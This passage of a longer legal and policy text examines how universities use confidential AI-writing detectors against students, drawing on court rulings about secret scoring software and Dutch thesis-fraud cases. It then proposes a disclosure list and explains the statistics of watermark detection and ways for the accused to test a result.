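Public bodies in Britain, including most universities, must also consider how their practices affect equality. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial and sex bias. The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The judges found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to check. The same reasoning should apply to a university that doesn't know how often its detector wrongly flags students who write in a second language. The university could test the tool on old essays without seeing anything the vendor keeps secret.

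### The Dutch rulings on AI in theses

In the Netherlands, the strongest protection for accused students is the standard of proof. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, requires an exam board to establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt. An American university that uses the "preponderance" standard, as Adelphi did, needs only to find fraud more likely than not. A flag with a 65% chance of being correct would meet that standard but fall far short of the Dutch one.

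A decision by Maastricht University's exam appeals board (Maastricht University, 2026) summarises the other duties. The exam board must gather all the relevant facts and give them to the student in time to respond. It must also state which rule the student broke and how. The heavier the penalty, the more closely a judge will check that it is proportionate.

The case concerned a law student whose paper had a Turnitin AI score of 100%. The appeals board held that even a 100% score can't be decisive alone, and that panels must consider it together with other concrete and verifiable circumstances. She still lost. Tutors had found that her spoken English was far weaker than the English in the paper, and that she could not explain its key concepts or reproduce its main arguments. She blamed stress and the month that had passed since she wrote it. The board accepted that she might forget her exact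 wording in that time, but not that she would forget the central ideas.

Two parts of the reasoning are weak. The board described the score as a 100% probability of AI use, but Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text it flags as AI-written. The board also listed the paper's "mechanical and generic" structure as separate evidence, although a detector may react to the same quality. The failed explanations are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on the software. The timing was also poor, since the student received the faculty's written defence on a Friday and the hearing was the following Monday.

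Courts elsewhere have been more willing to trust the examiners. In 2023 an administrative court in Munich ruled against an applicant for a master's course whose admission essay a detector had rated 45% AI. The court accepted the examiners' judgement that the essay was suspiciously polished, partly because the applicant's essay from the year before was much weaker.

In summer 2026 the Council of State decided three AI cases. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* compares them. The evidence in all three was faulty references, which anyone can check.

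The first student, at the University of Groningen, handed in a master's thesis with non-existent sources in the bibliography. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list and it had scrambled the entries. The exam board found fraud, declared his work for the course invalid and excluded him from it for a year. The university's appeals board upheld this, pointing to references in the main text that also seemed to be invented.

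A judge at the Council of State looked for the sources himself. According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), eight of the eleven disputed references matched sources in an earlier version of the bibliography, and the other three led to real articles. The student's supervisor had emailed him one of them. On August 12 the court annulled the decision and ordered the university to grade the thesis, though the examiner may lower the mark for carelessness. The university could have tested the student's explanation with a quick search, but neither board did.

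The second student, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, had used AI to compile her bibliographies from scratch. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used from the answers. She had submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. The court treated the bibliography as part of the assessed work and ruled against her. Her case was weaker than the Groningen student's because her programme had a clear rule and she had broken it, regardless of the quality of her main text.

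The third student, at Maastricht, denied using AI at all. Three of her four weekly literature reviews contained wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She said she had dyslexia and had worked from memory and incomplete notes with a poor internet connection. She submitted the notes, but the judge could not find the errors in them.

She lost, although Erasmus Magazine reports that there was no conclusive evidence and that the court regarded fraud as the best explanation. That is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt, since the best explanation can still be doubtful. The decision makes more sense if the notes had ruled out her account and left no other plausible one. An accused student who offers a specific explanation should check it against the documents before the panel does, because in both the Groningen and Maastricht cases the judge tested the student's story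 and the result decided the outcome.

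## Deciding what the accused must be told when the detector is confidential

The United States has no equivalent of the EU rule that lets a court or regulator decide how much of a trade secret the accused may see, and no American court has yet decided what a university must disclose about an AI detector. But judges have ruled on other confidential scoring tools in sentencing, teacher dismissals, welfare and murder trials. They disagree about whether a person may see how a tool works, but mostly agree that people need enough information to look for mistakes in their own result. A list of what to disclose about a flag can start with that information.

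### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis high risk, and he got six years in prison. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed his answers or turned them into a score. Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the program produced it.

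The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in State v. Loomis (2016). He had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other evidence pointed to a lower risk.

The court then barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that the vendor withholds its method, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often. The chief justice added that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

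A university that wants to keep its detector's workings secret will probably cite Loomis, but the ruling applies poorly to detectors. Loomis could check the inputs to his score, such as whether he really had twelve previous arrests. A detector's input is the essay itself, and the detector usually has the right text, so the dispute is almost entirely about how the detector gets from that text to a score, which is the part the university keeps secret. The sentencing judge also said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas a flag is often the reason an essay is under suspicion at all.

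Even where the inputs are facts, the accused may need more than the chance to check them. In a 2017 essay for Washington Monthly, Rebecca Wexler described Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole partly because of a high COMPAS score. An evaluator had answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although Rodríguez had had a clean record for the past decade. He could see the mistake, but he learned that it mattered only because other prisoners showed him their results. One man's score had dropped from 8 to 1 when the answer to that question changed. Similarly, an accused student needs to know which passages produced the flag as well as which file the software read.

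A campus can easily copy the warnings, but a panel can't learn from them how much to discount the score. A panel that reads "some studies have raised questions" could ignore the flag or ignore the warning. The detector's error rate on similar essays would be more useful.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average, and the district used an index based on the result:

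index = estimated effect of the teacher ÷ standard error of the estimate

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands, so teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings even though the difference between their scores meant nothing. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS withheld its code and method from the district as well as from the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access than an individual teacher would get. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not correct the mistake promptly, because a new analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's score.

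In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' procedural due process claim go ahead. He relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. The appeals court in *Banks* had held that a description of the laboratory's methods, and even a chance to cross-examine its director, could not replace an independent test.

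The school district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by demanding its secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that the district should then "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Similarly, if a detector's vendor won't disclose enough for the accused to answer a flag, a university can stop using flags as grounds for punishment. The Houston case settled later in 2017, without a final judgment on the constitutional question.

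Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. A student at a state university will therefore probably do better to argue that they can't check the score than that the detector is inaccurate.

The ruling best fits public employees with job protection and students facing expulsion from public universities. It does not bind private employers. The court also used "accuracy" narrowly, to mean that the software had correctly applied the vendor's method to the right data. A university could meet that standard by running the essay through the detector again and getting the same percentage, which would not show whether the student wrote it.

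### MiDAS: an accusation without a reason

Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for benefit fraud. According to the claimants' complaint in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a Sixth Circuit case, the software spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who truthfully reported no income for one of those weeks appeared to be lying. The system sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire through online accounts that many had stopped using, and it treated a failure to respond within ten days as proof of fraud. The penalty was four times the benefits, on top of repayment.

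Michigan's auditor general reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes people who lost homes and cars or had their wages docked because of the errors.

The main issue here was that the agency did not tell people why it suspected them, not trade secrecy. In 2019 the appeals court held that the claimants had described a clear violation of due process, because the agency had allegedly cut off benefits without proper notice or a hearing.

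Four claimants remained after the two sides exchanged evidence, and none had lost ongoing payments because of MiDAS. Their later notices identified the benefit period, the employer and the finding, and they could appeal before the state took any money. In 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly forbidden this procedure. The judges did not decide whether the notices were lawful, so the 2019 ruling is weaker support for an accused student than it appears on its own.

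The trial judge's reasoning is still useful. He thought the questionnaires were inadequate because they did not specify the alleged wrongdoing. He thought the later notices explained it well enough but came too late. A student also needs an explanation of the accusation before answering it. Adelphi sent Orion Newby its notice after his professor had found him responsible.

### K.W. v. Armstrong: a manual the vendor would not share

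Idaho used software to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found the tool unreliable. The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build it, and had never checked how many people received too little. When the state still allowed human reconsideration, it raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered.

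Part of each budget depended on scores from a booklet of about 20 pages. An assessor scored the person's abilities in it, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at particular answers but not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the state produce the booklet for appeals. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, objected that copying would cost it money and that people might prepare answers in advance.

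The judge weighed these objections under the Mathews test and ruled for the participants. He thought a protective order, which limits what people may do with confidential material, could remove most of the harm, especially if the state released only the parts needed for an appeal. Under a later settlement, participants could get copies of their completed booklets on request if they signed a form acknowledging the copyright.

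The state then chose a new assessment tool, and its owner, the professional association AAIDD, refused to let participants see the user's manual, although it sold the manual in its online shop. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), the same court refused to bar disclosure of the manual, even though the state's proposed notice already included every question, the person's rating for each one and the scoring key. The judge reasoned that only the manual explained what assessors should consider when choosing a rating, so without it participants could not effectively question an assessor who claimed to have followed the rules.

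The judge encouraged the two sides to agree on conditional disclosure. If they could not, independent assessors with access to the manual could help people challenge their results and testify for them. This is the best model for a campus because it separates the information everyone should receive from the information an expert can examine for them. A student with a written warning may not have the constitutional interest that the participants had in their benefits, but the arrangement would be sensible even where no law requires it.

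AAIDD also gave notice that it would not renew its contract. If a university buys a detector and only later promises disclosure, the vendor may likewise decline to renew, so the university should put its disclosure terms in the contract before signing.

### DNA software and the source code

Two state courts reached opposite results on whether defendants could see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that helps forensic scientists interpret mixed DNA samples.

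Prosecutors used the TrueAllele software to link Martell Chubbs to a 1977 murder. According to Tashea, in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, the trial judge allowed the defence to examine the code under a protective order, but the developer refused to hand it over. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the trial judge's order. It held that a defendant who wants a trade secret must show specifically why it is relevant and necessary to the defence, and that Chubbs had not done so. It also held that he could not use his right to confront witnesses to get privileged material before trial.

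New Jersey's appeals court ruled the other way in State v. Pickett (2021), another murder case. The developer of the DNA software had offered to let an expert read about 170,000 lines of code under supervision and take handwritten notes. The judges ordered it to give the defence the code and related documents under a protective order. They considered whether the defence had a rational basis for the request, how specific the request was, and whether such an order could protect the company. They noted that outside reviewers had found errors in the code of other DNA programs.

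Chubbs had to show that he needed the code before he could see it, which is hard when nobody on his side knows what it contains. The approach in Pickett is fairer because an expert can give a good reason to examine the code without having to predict what is wrong with it. But both men faced murder charges, and a student accused of cheating does not have the same constitutional rights or a court-appointed lawyer.

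Source code is also less useful for checking a classifier detector, because the model is mostly learned numbers, not instructions that an expert can read. Cybergenetics, the company behind the DNA software TrueAllele, argues that experts establish a program's reliability by running it on test data instead of reading its code. That argument is stronger for AI detectors than for DNA software, although reading the code could still reveal a mistake in how the detector extracts text from a file or divides it into passages.

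### Why vendors want secrecy, and how far a court order can help

Vendors usually defend secrecy by arguing that rivals could copy the detector and cheats could evade it. Fewer companies might build detectors if a rival could copy in minutes a model that took years to train. The Idaho publisher made a version of both arguments.

Wexler argues that giving a secret to an accused person's lawyers is different from publishing it. Judges in business disputes often order one company to show confidential information to another, with penalties for misuse. One judge ordered Coca-Cola to produce its formula, though the company gave up some of its factual arguments rather than comply. Wexler argues that criminal courts can use the same kind of order.

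Some vendors already share their code. The developer of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, gives defence teams access to its source code under a protective order. He claimed 54% of the US market in 2017, accepted the risk of leaks and said the business depended mainly on training and support. When a judge ordered New York City to hand over the code for its own DNA program, experts found an undisclosed function that probably helped the prosecution.

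This answers the investment argument well, at least in court. A university panel can't issue a protective order or punish someone for contempt, but it can have an expert sign a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor could sue if the expert broke it. Students should not have to accept a large financial risk to see the evidence against them.

Wexler accepts that some investigative methods have to stay secret to work. A watermark's secret key is a clear example, because if the key leaked, no later penalty would make the watermark trustworthy again. Only a neutral examiner should use the key.

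The evasion argument is weaker for a report on one essay, because a student would learn far less from it about what the detector flags than from repeated scans with a purchased copy. Neither argument justifies hiding the version number, the threshold, the file or the name of the person who checked the result.

### What public defenders say

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people about software that police and prosecutors use as evidence, such as facial recognition and DNA programs. Thirteen were public defenders, and the other four were technical or legal experts who worked with them.

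Some lawyers did not know there was software to challenge. Interviewees believed that police sometimes hid their use of facial recognition and mentioned only the eyewitness who later picked out the suspect. DNA laboratories did not always name the program in their reports, and lawyers without special training missed the wording that showed one had been used. Police could also describe a facial recognition match as only an investigative lead, which prevented the defence from asking for a hearing on its reliability.

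An accusation of AI use can hide a detector's role in the same way. For example, a lecturer scans an essay, gets a flag, rereads the essay and reports only that the style seems wrong. The student then defends their style without knowing that a flag may have shaped the lecturer's opinion. An institution should therefore disclose every scan, including those it does not intend to rely on.

Other information did not exist or came with conditions. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another described police who kept only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. A university should reject a contract with a clause like that.

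When a judge was about to let the defence examine the software, prosecutors or vendors sometimes withdrew the software evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This helped the defendant, but later defendants learned nothing about the software. A university that drops a detector score halfway through a case should tell the panel why, and should not simply continue with the lecturer's opinion if the score prompted that opinion.

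Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors, judges or vendors, so the study covers only one side, and 17 interviews can't show how common these problems are. Public defenders know the law and can sometimes pay an expert. Students usually have neither advantage, so the same obstacles are probably harder to overcome on campus.

### The disclosure list

The legal minimum for a student is lower than these cases might suggest. Goss requires only an explanation of the evidence, and no court has held that this includes a detector's error rates. *AI Detection Tools and Academic Punishment*, an article in an undergraduate law review, makes the sensible argument that a hearing loses its value under Goss if the student can't learn the detector's methods and error rates. In the article's own test, ZeroGPT rated George W. Bush's 2001 inaugural address 83% AI-generated. The list below sets a standard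 for a fair procedure, so in some places it asks for more than the law does.

| Item | Who gets it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version, settings and scan date | The accused, always | Error rates may change when the vendor updates the software |
| Threshold, and who set it | The accused, always | The accused can see how close the result was |
| Full report, with the flagged passages | The accused, always | A percentage alone does not show what to defend |
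| The exact file and the text the software read | The accused, always | The accuser may have scanned a draft, a template or the wrong file |
| False positive rates for similar writers, text types and lengths | The accused, always | The general rate may not fit this essay |
| Known limits, including permitted editing | The accused, always | The accused may recognise an innocent explanation |
| Who reviewed the flag, and what they checked | The accused, always | The accused can see whether anyone looked beyond the score |
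| Results of every other scan | The accused, always | The accuser can't report only the flags |
| Studies behind the error rates | The accused, on request | Most people won't need them, but an adviser may |
| Staff messages about the flag | The accused, on request | The institution may need to remove other people's details |
| Numbers of essays scanned, flagged and later cleared | The accused, on request | They help to estimate how many flags are false |
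| Model, source code and training examples | Neutral examiner only | They have commercial value, and few students could interpret them |
| Secret watermark key | Neutral examiner only | A leak could let people remove or forge watermarks |
| Other students' flagged essays | Neutral examiner only | They contain private information |

The accused should receive the "always" items with the first notice, without having to ask, because people often don't know what to request. In the Idaho case, almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and even experienced lawyers in Jin and Salehi's study missed software that a laboratory report had described without naming it. Collecting the items takes some staff time, but most of them are the same for every essay scanned with the same version of the detector.

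Staff should save the report and the file on the day of the scan, because a student who receives only a later rescan's result can't check the result that started the case. Staff should also keep the text as the software extracted it, because the scored passage may include headings, quotations or an assignment template.

The error rates need the most care. An institution can give every accused student the rates for its main groups of writers and let the student decide which are relevant. It should not choose a figure by guessing the student's first language or disability. If nobody has measured the rate for short essays or second-language writers, the notice should say so, because that is useful information for a panel. The institution should not substitute the vendor's average.

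For a watermark detector, the equivalent figures are the number of words tested and the probability that human text of that length would match the watermark by chance. The university can disclose both without revealing the key. It should also say whether anyone has tried to forge the watermark, because the probability of a chance match does not account for deliberate framing.

Freelancers can add the "always" items to the contract clause suggested earlier, and publishers can adopt them voluntarily at little cost. Writers often receive only a screenshot of a percentage, which leaves out most of the list.

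Poor disclosure is usually easy to spot. The accused may get a percentage without a report, or an accuracy claim without a false positive rate. Evidence may arrive during the hearing, as Haishan Yang said some of his did. Staff may answer every question with "the vendor won't tell us", even questions about what staff did themselves.

### What vendors publish

Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram already publish enough to fill in part of the list.

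In 2023, Turnitin also released a comparison of native English speakers and English learners that found almost the same false positive rate for both groups in texts of at least 300 words. That comparison provides little evidence about later versions of the software.

GPTZero has published accuracy figures, but a student accused because of a "mixed" result should ask for the false positive rate for that label, because the rate for the "AI" label doesn't measure how often human writing is labeled "mixed".

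Pangram has published more about its error rates for particular kinds of writing, including academic essays, and has released a technical report on how it trained an early model. The details of Pangram's scoring windows and the 0.75 cut-off described earlier came from NeurIPS, a customer. A university can ask for similar details and pass them on to the accused.

The public figures describe the product in general, so they can't show which version scored a particular essay, which file the lecturer uploaded or whether anyone read it. The institution holds most of that information. It also has to supply the rate at which its detector flags AI editing that its own rules permit, which it can estimate only by running a test. Vendor secrecy therefore accounts for very little of the information missing from most accusations.

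### What a thin notice looks like

A Michigan notice to people accused by MiDAS said, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". According to the claimants' complaint, the notice gave no factual basis for the accusation. The earlier questionnaire asked whether they had intentionally provided false information, yes or no, and listed possible motives such as "I needed the money". An innocent person could deny the accusation but had no specific facts to dispute.

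A university would be repeating this mistake if it wrote: "Our software detected AI in your essay. Please explain why you used it." A better notice for an invented case might read:

> Dr Patel scanned your history essay on 5 March with Detector X, version 4.1. The software marked paragraphs 2, 3 and 6, which make up 41% of the text, as probably AI-written. We ask questions about any result above 20%. We attach the full report, the file you submitted and the text that the software read. The vendor reports that the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 200 human-written essays. We have no figure for essays as short as yours or for people writing in a second language. The software may also flag grammar correction, which our rules allow. Dr Patel compared the essay with your January coursework and found no other sign of AI use. A second detector did not flag it. You can ask us for the vendor's test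 results and for staff messages about this case. Please reply by 26 March. You may bring an adviser to the meeting.

The student can now answer each part of the case, for example by producing drafts of the three paragraphs or showing that a grammar tool changed them. The university also has to set out its own evidence in the notice, which here is one flag and one clean result, with nothing to corroborate the flag. A careful integrity officer might read the notice and close the case without a hearing.

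## Letting the accused test the detector without revealing its secret key

A student who receives a full notice knows which paragraphs the software marked and how often it wrongly flags human writing, but still has to take the result on trust. To check it, someone must run the detector again on text the student helps choose.

### Reading about a detector and testing it

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that rules on automated decisions concentrate on explaining them and neglect "evidentiary rights", meaning the affected person's right to gather evidence about the system. Someone told that their risk score was 0.73 cannot tell whether it is right. Stewart distinguishes three ways to check a result. Verification confirms that the system processed the right data correctly. Comparison sets the result beside those of similar people. Testing means submitting changed inputs and seeing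 how the output responds. The disclosure list covers most of the verification and some of the comparison, but it does not let the accused test the detector.

Stewart's proposal would let people request access within 30 days of a decision and run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made it. They would see scores but not the model itself. For education, the proposal allows only limited access, or access through a representative.

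The evidence comes from 168 legal cases about algorithms. Of the resolved cases, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Four people who received detailed explanations but had no access all lost. Stewart accepts that selection probably accounts for much of the gap, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and judges may grant access more readily in strong ones. One researcher coded every case, and the cases covered seven fields, none of which was education. The figures fit the claim that an explanation rarely wins a case by itself, but they can't show that testing would have changed the results, and Orion Newby beat Adelphi without testing Turnitin.

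Testing a detector also differs from testing hiring software. In Stewart's main example, a job applicant changes her graduation year and her score rises, which suggests that the software penalises age. A detector is supposed to react to wording, so a lower score after a student rewrites a sentence proves little. The student would have stronger evidence if the score fell when she removed only the title and reference list, or if the detector flagged essays she had written in a supervised exam.

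### A watermark test, step by step

A watermark detector is easier to check than a classifier because its result comes from counting. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a simple and influential design. With a secret key, it works like this:

1. Before the AI system writes a word, the software combines the key with the word or words just before it and uses the result to start a random number generator.
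2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and the same preceding words always produce the same split.
3. The system makes green words slightly more likely. Where only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", this makes almost no difference, so the mark is weak in formulaic text and computer code.
4. To check a text later, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green words. It does not need the AI model.

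The software really counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same. If T is the number of words, G the number of green ones and g the share of the vocabulary on the green list, then

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally differs from the expected number. So z is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

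Suppose a detector finds 140 green words in a 400-word essay, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Someone who does not know the key should use about 100 green words. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7, so z is 40 ÷ 8.7, or about 4.6. The chance of a count this high in human text is about 2 in a million.

| Green words out of 400 | z | Chance in human text | Expected false flags in 10 million human texts |
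|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.3 | about 1% | about 105,000 |
| 130 | 3.5 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 2,700 |
| 140 | 4.6 | about 2 in a million | about 19 |

Even at 140, a service that checked 10 million human texts would expect to wrongly flag about 19 of them. A university that checked 10,000 human essays would expect 0.02 such flags, so coincidence would be a poor explanation of a match there. The accused needs to know both how many texts were scanned and how many keys the checker tried, because testing one essay against ten keys creates ten opportunities for a false match.

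The table relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for events this rare. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) recommends an exact formula. For 140 green words, it gives about 5 in a million, or about 53 false flags instead of 19. A panel would reach the same view with either figure, but a vendor that quotes very small probabilities should use the exact formula.

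### What the counts show and what needs the key

With T, G and g, anyone with a spreadsheet can recalculate the result. They can't confirm that the 140 green words were really green.

| What the accused wants to know | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the probability follow from the counts? | The accused, from T, G and g |
| Was the result far above the threshold or only just above it? | The accused, if they know the threshold |
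| Did the software read roughly the right amount of text? | The accused, by comparing T with the essay's length |
| Were the words counted as green really on the green list? | Someone with the key |
| Do the green words cluster in one paragraph or quotation? | Someone with the key, who can report counts for each paragraph |
| Was this the key in use when the student wrote the essay? | The provider, or an examiner with its records |
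| Who put the marked words into the essay? | Nobody, from the watermark alone |

If a report gives only the result "watermark detected," the accused cannot do even the first three checks. A university can insist on receiving the counts, because disclosing them does not reveal the key.

### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that each word written without the key has the same chance, g, of being green, whatever the colours of the other words. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly assumes that people who do not know the key write independently of it. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) points out that this removes the need for a statistical model of how people write, so in theory a writer's style should not matter.

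Repetition breaks the assumption that each word's colour is independent of the others. A word always has the same colour after the same preceding words, so if the second word of a phrase is green once, it is green every time. A lab report that uses such a phrase 20 times gains 20 green words from it instead of the expected 5. In a 400-word text, that raises z by about 1.7, even if no AI was used.

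Fernandez and colleagues measured false positives on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, using ten keys, for a million tests per setting. Earlier studies had used only about 500 texts. The actual false positive rate far exceeded the rate predicted by the formula. Repeated formatting in one human-written passage produced a result with a predicted probability of about one in a billion trillion.

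The remedy is to use the exact formula and count each combination of word and preceding words only once. With both changes, the actual rate matched the predicted one in almost every setting. A million tests are too few to confirm a rate of 2 in a million, so the evidence for a probability that small is mostly mathematical. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested skipping repeats, and the accused should ask whether the detector does so. If it doesn't, people with a small vocabulary might be falsely flagged more often because they reuse more phrases.

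Counting each combination once per essay doesn't correct for repetition across essays. If a student's favourite phrase happens to be green, it will be green in all of their work, so two weak matches on the same student are not fully independent. Thirty students who quote the same passage all get the same number of green words from it, so the examiner should remove quotations before counting.

The assumption also fails when someone openly copies watermarked text. An essay about chatbots that quotes ChatGPT at length may contain a real watermark even though the writer did nothing wrong.

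### Why the key has to stay secret

Anyone who knows the secret key can more easily remove or forge the watermark, so it can appear in text that the accused person did not generate with the provider's model. If the key leaks, the provider can use a new key for new text. But the old key could no longer settle an accusation about text that turned up later, because nobody could be sure whether the watermark was added before the leak or after it.

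A provider can keep the key secret and still disclose the size of the green list and how the detector treats repeated phrases, which the accused needs to check the calculation. Unlimited use of a detector could weaken the key's secrecy, so some providers restrict who may use one and how often. Google's guidance to developers who build their own text watermarks offers three choices: keep the detector private, let others send it text without giving them the software, or release it for anyone to download.

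### Six ways to give access

| Form of access | What it proves | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a frozen version | The same software gives the same result for the same file | Low, if the vendor keeps old versions and keys | Ordinary software practice, but the buyer has to require it |
| Limited queries | How the detector treats other texts that the accused chooses | Low for the accused; the vendor has to run a restricted service | Working public services for images and audio; a proposal for contested decisions |
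| Neutral examiner | The count is right and the detector used the correct key | An expert's fee and perhaps weeks of delay | Courts have long used expert review; new to most campuses |
| Publicly checkable watermark | The text carries the provider's mark, without anyone having to trust the provider's detector | High for the provider, low for the accused | In use for signed files; research for text |
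| Cryptographic proof | A detector fixed in advance really produced this result | Specialist engineering and extra computing | Research |
| Search of the provider's logs | The provider's system did, or did not, produce closely matching text | High, mainly in privacy | Possible where logs exist, but the accused can't run it alone |

At a minimum, an institution should offer to rerun the detector with the saved inputs and software version, which Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend keeping. A rerun catches uploads of the wrong file, mistyped scores and software that gives a different answer each time. It can't catch a mistake built into the detector, because the detector will repeat it.

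Letting the accused run a limited number of queries gives them more control. Stewart sets the limit at 50 to stop people from mapping the whole system, but the right number for a watermark depends on how much each answer reveals. A service that answers only "detected" or "not detected" reveals less than one that gives exact counts. An institution can give the accused full counts for the contested essay and yes-or-no answers for any other text. Stewart also wants vendors to log the tests, because a company could otherwise make its software perform better in test mode than in ordinary use.

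A neutral examiner can check almost everything in the table of questions above. Under a confidentiality agreement, the provider gives the examiner the key and the saved version, and the examiner rebuilds the green lists, recounts the words and reports the counts for each paragraph. Mixing the contested essay with about 20 human-written ones and removing the names helps keep the examiner from knowing which essay is contested.

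The best precedent is *State v. Chun* (2008), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided whether courts could rely on the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine used in drink-driving cases. Its manufacturer, Draeger, let two software firms examine the source code, one for the defendants and one for the company. The review found an error that could produce a wrong reading when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court accepted the machine on conditions that included correcting this error.

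The firms in *Chun* each worked for one side, but the arrangement still exposed a specific fault that the manufacturer had to fix. One review served drivers across the state. Universities could copy that by jointly paying for a review of each version of a widely used detector. Individual cases would then need only the recount. Code review suits a watermark detector because the program that counts green words is short enough for an expert to read.

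Publicly checkable watermarks would remove the need for an examiner. The provider would mark text with a private key, and anyone could check it with a matching public key that could not be used to add marks. Digital signatures on documents already work this way, as does C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin, which OpenAI uses for images. But that information is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies text into an essay. Researchers have proposed publicly checkable watermarks in the words themselves, and the main difficulty is that ordinary editing can break them. Publishing the detector for a green-list watermark is no substitute, because that would reveal the secret key.

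A cryptographic proof lets the accused check the provider's result without learning the secret key. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the detector and key without revealing them. Later it issues a proof that the committed detector, run on the accused's essay, gave the reported result. Anyone can check this proof. This would stop a provider from changing the key or threshold after an accusation. It would not show that the threshold was sensible or that the accused had put the watermark there, and the proof could be valid even if the detector was faulty and its result wrong.

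A search of the provider's logs checks whether the chatbot ever wrote this text, which is closer to what the panel wants to know. TIMEWELL, a Japanese training company, lists this kind of retrieval as one of the three serious ways to identify AI text. A long, close match would be strong evidence unless the student had pasted their own essay into the chatbot for feedback, since the chatbot may repeat whole paragraphs almost unchanged. The search therefore has to separate what the chatbot wrote from what the user had typed first.

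Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the student could have used another provider or the log may no longer exist. Keeping everyone's conversations in case of a future cheating dispute would seriously intrude on privacy. Students can usually export their own chat history for free, and a university can invite them to. It should not treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, since the history may include health questions or family problems.

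### The same options for a classifier detector

Classifiers have no secret key, so there is less reason to restrict access to them. A rerun again needs the frozen version. A limited number of queries is easy to provide and lets students measure how the detector treats their own writing. Suppose a detector has an advertised false positive rate of 1%, and a student submits 20 pieces written under supervision or before chatbots existed. If it flags three of them, the advertised rate almost certainly does not apply to this student, since a 1% rate would produce that many flags only about once in 1,000 such tests. If it flags none, the student's own rate could still be as high as about 15%, so a clean set does little to support the accusation. The student should name the pieces before anyone scans them and report every result. An accuser who uses several detectors should follow the same rule.

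For a classifier, a neutral examiner would run it on essays of known origin. This takes more work than recounting green words because someone has to collect the essays, but the institution can reuse the results in later cases. Classifiers have no equivalent of a publicly checkable watermark, since there is no mark to check. Cryptographic proof is possible in principle, but it takes far more computing because a classifier does so many calculations per passage. It would also show only that the vendor really ran the classifier, which is less important because the usual doubt is whether the result is right. A log search still works because it does not depend on the detector, and a match would be corroborating evidence.

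### Public checking tools and marking duties

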